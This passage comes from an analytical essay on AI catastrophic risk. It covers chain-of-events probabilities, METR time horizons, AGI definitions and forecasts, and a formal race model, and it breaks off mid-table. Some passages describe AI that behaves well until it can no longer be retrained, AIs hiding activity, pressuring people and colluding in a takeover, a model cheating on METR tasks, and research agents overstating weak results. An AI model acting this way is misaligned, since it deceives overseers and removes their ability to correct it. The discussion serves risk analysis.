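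Finally, the damage could last because a few people want it to. Bales suggests that AI could concentrate wealth and power, while surveillance and autonomous weapons could make rulers very hard to overthrow. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term *lock-in* for events that make a particular distribution of power, or a set of values or institutions, effectively permanent. Fairly limited AI could be enough to support a dictatorship of this kind. But every past dictatorship has ended, often because soldiers refused orders or the ruler died and his heirs quarreled. To make one permanent, AI would probably have to replace the soldiers and officials whose loyalty every dictator needs, which would require much more capable systems.

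| Account | What makes the loss permanent | AI it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Another danger, such as nuclear war | Systems that existed in 2022 |
| Kasirzadeh | A worldwide collapse that survivors can't reverse | Many specialized systems and agents that together replace nearly 40 percent of jobs |
| Bales | A small elite, or AI that nobody controls | Equal to people or better at a growing range of tasks |
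| Christiano | Systems that people can't outthink or remove | Better than people at reasoning about much of society |
| Kulveit and colleagues | An economy and government that no longer need people | Able to replace people in most of their roles |

So the accounts with the clearest explanation of why the harm would be permanent tend to require the most capable AI. The exception is the risk-factor account, in which nuclear weapons or a pathogen do the lasting damage. That account is probably the best basis for arguing that today's limited systems threaten humanity's whole future.

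### Long chains and many routes

Critics often object that extinction requires a long chain of events. In a useful version of this objection, Sienicki and Sienicki accept that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But they distinguish three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence) and insist that every step toward one of them needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't show that people would fail to recover.

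Kasirzadeh's scenario has roughly six steps: AI causes serious harm in several areas, people fail to repair it, a large shock arrives, the damage spreads around the world, governments fail to contain it, and the survivors never recover. If each step has the same probability, given the steps before it, the probability of all six is that number raised to the sixth power.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
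|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 74% |

Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance should therefore give the whole story less than a 2 percent chance. Adding detail to a scenario can only make it less probable, even though detailed scenarios feel more convincing than vague ones. Christiano concedes this about his own account, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely.

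The calculation is easy to get wrong, though, because the probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose each of six steps would have a 20 percent chance in a healthy society, but the chances rise as things get worse, to 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent. The whole chain then has a 1.6 percent chance, about 250 times what you get by using 20 percent throughout. The accumulative hypothesis claims that the chances rise like this, so a critic who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results has assumed that the hypothesis is false.

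A catastrophe can also happen in more than one way, but the routes to irreversible collapse aren't independent, because they all require the survivors to fail to recover. Ten independent routes with a 1.6 percent chance each would give about a 15 percent chance of at least one disaster. Suppose instead that each of ten routes has a 3.1 percent chance of causing a worldwide collapse, and that survivors have a 1 percent chance of never recovering, whatever the cause. The chance of at least one collapse is then about 27 percent, but the chance of a permanent one is only 0.27 percent. Even with a thousand routes, it couldn't exceed 1 percent.

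Sienicki and Sienicki write this as

*p* × (1 − *Q*),

where *p* is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint if it happens. They then add a separate term for permanent outcomes that involve no such catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* belongs in that second term, so the 1 percent limit doesn't apply to it. They put no numbers on any of this. Most evidence about present AI bears on *p*, while the dispute about existential risk is largely about *Q*.

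The estimate also depends on which probabilities people multiply. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead consider "survival stories", the different ways humanity might survive. If there were four and each had an 80 percent chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 41 percent. A skeptical person will therefore estimate a low risk by multiplying the chances of each step toward disaster, but a high risk by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that this model must be more complicated to cover accumulative risk as well.

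Extinction is the hardest of the permanent outcomes to reach. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, spread across every climate. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways AI could kill everyone. According to Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out nuclear war because, although it might kill billions, there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. But it found extinction plausible if AI secretly produced enormous quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases.

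The Breakthrough Journal article calls this inconsistent and questions why an AI that could commandeer factories to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. One possible answer is that warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, whereas ordinary chemical plants already make potent greenhouse gases. But it would be difficult to produce those gases in secret. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was producing CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

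Whichever side is right about the gases, the scenario gives little support to the scale argument, because a system that can take over part of the chemical industry, hide what it is doing and keep going for years is not a limited one. The nuclear result is more relevant, since how AI might contribute to a war that kills billions is a question in its own right. According to the paper, extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. That seems right for deciding whether AI is "dangerous", but accepting it means giving up the claim about humanity's entire future.

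### If AI turns out to be a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a much earlier step in the chain, where people fail to repair the harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, at about the pace of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They expect this pace because a new method has no effect on society until somebody turns it into a product, other people decide to use the product, and industries reorganize around it. Each stage can only happen so fast, so a sudden jump in what AI can do needn't cause a sudden jump in its effects. They expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

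If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have time to adapt, and some of the mechanisms in Christiano's and Kulveit's accounts become much weaker. But slow change doesn't rule out accumulative risk. Greenhouse gases also built up over decades, and people didn't use enough of that time to respond. In the toy model, time helps only if people use it to reduce *h* or get better at repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something like better repairs, since they want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. In slides summarizing the work, Narayanan says of the world's preparation for such risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

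They are also describing what they think is the median outcome, and they don't give probabilities. Someone could fully accept their prediction and still believe there is a one in ten chance of something far worse. That chance matters more than the median outcome when judging whether AI might be extremely dangerous.

One reply, *ai is not normal technology*, grants that the essay it answers is probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But it argues that this is the wrong question, and considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also says that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The trials in which AI beat expert human persuaders do suggest that cautious estimates of AI's abilities can quickly become outdated. They are weaker evidence against the essay's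 claim about diffusion, because AI can do well in a trial without changing how a society makes decisions.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Breakthrough Journal also argues that the fear of rogue superintelligence has taken time and attention away from the more obvious risk that people will misuse AI. Others have said that it distracts from bias, surveillance and lost jobs. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who criticizes the harm AI already does, and that hers weren't as "existentially serious".

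The complaint has some force against arguments about decisive risk. Researchers and money are limited, and work on controlling a future superintelligence may do nothing for someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm. The complaint applies much less to an argument that starts from present harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, the way to prevent the collapse of 2040 is to reduce fraud, disinformation and insecure devices now, and to have the regulators of different industries share what they find. In the toy model, reducing *h* from 24 points to 16 triples the shock that society can survive and halves the everyday damage. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal want more attention paid to how governments and criminals might misuse AI, so they and Kasirzadeh would agree on quite a lot of the work.

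Part of the complaint still holds, however, because ranking present harms by how much they contribute to a future collapse can give strange priorities. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and an algorithm that wrongly refuses loans to a small minority might never threaten civilization. Those people still deserve a remedy, but campaigners who justify every reform by its effect on human survival would have trouble explaining why. They would also make the case for fixing well-documented harms depend on the weakest step in the argument. Likewise, protecting power grids from attack is worth the money even if every society would eventually recover from a blackout.

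## How far AI is from general human ability and how soon it could arrive

Most accounts of a permanent catastrophe require AI that can replace people in most of their roles or outthink them. The race argument does too, and its first premise is that such AI could plausibly arrive within decades. How plausible that is depends on what today's systems still can't do and how fast they are improving.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero, had gone unproved for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified, meaning that a computer program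 checked every step, but adds that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

On the same day, the testing organization METR released results from an exercise in which AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

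AI has improved fastest on tasks that software can score, such as proving theorems, because developers can most easily train it on these by trial and error. Most tests of AI also consist of such tasks, because they are easy to grade. High scores can make AI seem closer to general human ability than it is, since the tests mostly leave out work that takes an experienced person to judge, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth running.

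### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is roughly

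1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ].

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives a success rate of one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of all 12-hour tasks. If *β* were 0.6, the model would reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

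The highest figures are much less reliable than the lower ones. To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models now complete nearly all of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. As a result, its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

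Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model broke the rules on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

Even a precise time horizon would be easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in METR's chart came from models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

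METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that METR lists: software scores them, they involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a mistake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative sample, and concludes that the measurement tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers. That is too dismissive, because a model that goes from 4-minute tasks to 12-hour ones has improved enormously at something. But the criticism does apply to reading "12 hours" as the amount of office work a model can take over.

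METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). The failed test designs come from this update. In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### How well AI does real research

OpenAI has data on real work because its researchers hand many of their tasks to coding agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without help.

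| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's curve to these numbers, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below the 12 hours METR measured for a model released in February, but the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than in METR's own tests.

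The same curve gives a very different trend for reliable work. At 80 percent success, the horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. This agrees with Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, who argues that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon has grown much more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. So AI can be improving quickly at tasks it sometimes completes while hardly improving at tasks people can safely leave to it. (Both fits rest on two points each, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder tasks, which would hide some progress.)

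A whole research project is harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The study gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. The original researchers, who had worked on the questions for months, then graded the agents' papers.

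The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. The agents started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents tended to add caveats instead of redoing the work.

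An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed on one of the questions in nearly all the same ways. But two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favored their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results describe AI in the summer of 2026 better than at the end of the year.

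Research is only a small part of what people do for a living. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture, and people judged whether a client would accept the results. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it shows how far performance on paid work can lag behind test scores, since GPT-5 could already complete 3-hour software tasks half the time.

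### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026: 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condensed the conversation when it got long.

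This memory mattered more than how much reasoning Astra did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no extended reasoning, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially solved more than the first.

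Astra's fair score for comparison with Sol's 7.8 percent is 62.7 percent, because both came from the Standard harness. Many people instead use Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from the adapter. The adapter score seems better for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

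Astra learned unfamiliar games very well. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### A score for the whole range of abilities

A test of general ability should cover more than games and software. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, divides human cognition into ten areas and weights each at 10 percent, so a score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

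GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and 4 for vision. It got zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. Once a conversation ended, these models kept nothing from it unless other software fed it back to them, whereas a person can learn a colleague's name on Monday and still know it on Friday.

Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scored 90 percent on speed would gain 9 points toward AGI even if it could remember nothing. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in memory would get 90 percent overall. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead, the same system would get zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

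They also warn about workarounds that hide a weakness, such as giving a model an enormous amount of text to reread because it can't remember. Astra's notes and condensed conversations are examples. Someone who wants to know whether AI thinks as people do should discount these workarounds, but for judging danger, it matters only whether they work. An agent that reads yesterday's notes each morning may do a month-long job well, or it may leave out of the notes something it later needs.

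### Who says that AGI has arrived

Soon after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration, and his own verdict was "proto-AGI".

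Elon Musk went further on November 22, two days after the Riemann announcement, and said superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, defines AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter on upcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important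 parts of many tasks.

| Who | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | None stated | AGI is here |
| Musk | None stated | Superintelligence is here |
| Mollick | Most experts, most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost AGI |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Doesn't claim that Astra is AGI |
| LeCun | Examples from driving and physical skill | No superintelligence |

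Mollick leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, while LeCun's examples are all physical. The two could agree on everything AI can and can't do and still disagree about how far it is from general human ability. *A Definition of AGI* also excludes physical skill, so a system could meet its definition even if it controlled a robot badly. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term "AGI" began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

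People also disagree about whether current models can recognize a good research question, abandon a bad approach, or keep learning over weeks of work, and better definitions wouldn't settle that. Evidence from METR and from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that they do these things poorly. A definition that requires these skills therefore excludes the models tested so far, while one limited to problems that software can check might already include the best of them.

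### Why people expect AGI within decades

The human brain is proof that general intelligence is physically possible and can run on roughly 20 watts. If thinking depends on what the brain's parts do rather than what they are made of, engineers should eventually be able to build something equivalent. But we can't infer from this how long that would take. Engineers have been trying to build a commercial fusion plant since the 1950s, even though the Sun is proof that nuclear fusion can produce energy.

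Growth in computing power suggests that the wait needn't be so long. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020, for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by that estimate a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵, some 20 times as many. Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. GPT-4 clearly wasn't AGI, so computing power isn't enough by itself, but it is no longer an obvious obstacle.

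Developers are using more computing power each year and getting more out of it. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. It also found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which makes the same amount of computing power about 2.8 times as effective each year. Together, the two trends multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year (4 × 2.8).

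Growth in computing power will probably slow by the mid-2030s unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for it. Epoch found that the cost of training the leading models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in eight years.

We can also estimate a date by extending measured trends. Suppose an AI system that can do a single task that would take a person a year (2,000 hours) would be close to AGI, at least for work on a computer. The table shows when several trends would reach that point.

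| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 12 hours in February 2026 | 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| METR's tests, 12 hours in February 2026 | 7 months, METR's original estimate | Mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks at 50% success, 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks at 80% success, 16 minutes in October 2026 | 19 months | About 2047 |

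Even the slowest trend reaches a year of work within about 20 years. METR's wide confidence interval hardly matters here, because starting from 5 hours instead of 66 delays the result by only 15 months at the fastest rate. The main weakness of these projections is that they assume the trends will continue. Nobody has shown that a thousand-hour project is just a longer version of a ten-hour one, and the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed for reasons that had little to do with the length of the task, such as settling for poor evidence.

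### When AI helps to build AI

All these trends could speed up if AI does more of the research, because better AI would then produce better AI sooner. This is an amplifying loop like those in the previous sections, and people in the field call it *recursive self-improvement*.

The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many tests, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

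Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, but even if the figure were accurate, it could fit with a company that is only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*].

If AI does 55 percent of the research work 12 times as fast as people, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still do the remaining 45 percent at the old speed. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least 90 percent of the work, including much of what it currently does badly, such as choosing what to investigate.

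Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR admits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR estimates that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times.

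If a doubled pace of progress lasted, someone who thought AGI needed another 24 years at the old pace would now expect it in 12. This assumes the acceleration extends to everything AGI requires, and AI's failures on judgment tasks are the best reason to doubt that it does.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI, so their dates need to be given with their definitions. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in spring 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and revise predictions. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future, in April 2025.

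| Forecast | What has to exist | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047, 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens by then |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a conversation test, a language test and a school math exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
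| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes a much harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI that does any coding job as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 in the story |

*AI 2027* lays out a dated scenario. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

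Small changes in the wording of a question can move forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed when machines would be able to do every *task*, and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The first group gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

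Forecasters who work closely with the evidence also make large errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes Cotra's January prediction that METR's longest measured time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance that it would be under 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Naam says *AI 2027* makes the opposite error, greatly overestimating the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

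The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the slowest in the table, apart from AI Impacts' question about occupations, so it gives the premise a demanding test. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 percent. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, which means about half of that 80 percent falls by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

A 40 percent chance within 24 years counts as "plausible within decades". The premise would still hold if a skeptic cut the estimate to 10 percent.

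Combining medians like this is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, at 20, 50 and 90 percent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 19, 40 and 27 percent, with a median of 27 percent. The panel was also asked whether most of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, and as the arguments over Astra show, agreement could come years after AGI does.

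### Mars, Rutherford and the time needed to prepare

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed there yet, so overpopulation is a remote problem that people could deal with when the planet starts to fill up.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He instead compares AI development to preparing to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe or drink there. OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 strengthens his point.

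Russell's version shows that an outcome people are deliberately working toward deserves thought beforehand, but not that they will succeed soon or that the result will be deadly. Everyone already knows that Mars has no breathable air, while the claim that AGI would be dangerous needs its own argument. Ng still has a point, because people can waste a lot of effort preparing for a technology whose design they can't foresee.

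Russell's other analogy is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But Szilard didn't yet know of a material that would sustain the reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after Szilard's idea. So people still had some years to prepare after the sudden breakthrough.

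Optimistic experts have also been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His mistake and Rutherford's are equally good reasons to distrust confident predictions about whether a technology will arrive.

Russell's stronger reply doesn't depend on an early date. He argues that if astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait until the 49th year to start work. When to begin depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control AI with general human ability, but if it takes 24 years, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance that the AI arrives first.

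## Whether rivalry makes advanced AI less safe

AI with general human ability could cause a catastrophe even if a single careful organization built it without competitors. The chance of that, *c*₀ in the race argument's arithmetic, may already be substantial.

One reason is misalignment. Developers train AI by rewarding results, but can't look inside it to check exactly what it has learned to pursue. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries but has learned to pick the nearest red object. In a different field, it picks red peppers too. Somebody would soon notice the peppers and retrain it. But an AI as capable as its developers could work out that they would retrain it if they noticed it had learned the wrong goal, and behave well until they could no longer retrain it.

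An AI that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to kill people. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely disarm another. He worries more that it would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Few people now have both the skill and the wish to do this, and AGI could supply the skill.

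Whoever controls AGI could also use it to take power, since it could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. This danger may be greatest when one developer has no rivals, so competition could reduce it.

### How many copies one developer could run

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that, contrary to a common assumption, AI could overpower humans without being far cleverer than them. He imagines an AI, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He also assumes that training it takes vastly more computing power than running it, as in a model by Ajeya Cotra.

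He calculates from her estimates that the developer could run several hundred million copies of the AI for a year each with the computing power used to train it. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might reach billions.

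The starting number depends heavily on how big the training run is. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, it needs about 3 × 10²² in a year. Three hundred million copies would then need around 10³¹, or 500,000 times what Epoch estimates for training GPT-4. If the first AGI took only 100 times as much as GPT-4, the same computing power would run about 60,000 copies, which is a large company rather than a large country. (It would run more if each copy needed less computing power than a brain.)

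Karnofsky considers the reply that people could switch the servers off. He thinks the AIs would wait until they were spread throughout the economy, and could meanwhile pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He doesn't think it would help if many companies had their own AIs, because the AIs might side with one another against people.

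Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on that last assumption. He sets aside why AIs would attack and asks only whether they could win if they did. Copies of one model might well share an aim, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all of them copies of the same model, cooperated readily. Systems from competing developers would have less reason to cooperate. He makes a good case that widespread misalignment would be catastrophic even without superintelligence, but leaves open how likely such misalignment is.

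### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how many precautions developers would take if each wanted to finish first. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ* (mu). Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is

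*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

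The larger *μ* is, the more ability matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 4, dropping them closes only a quarter of the gap.

The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

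Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*, so it also loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

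*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5. They do worse because neither can trust the other to be careful. If *e* falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

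### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table applies the paper's formulas to five examples.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
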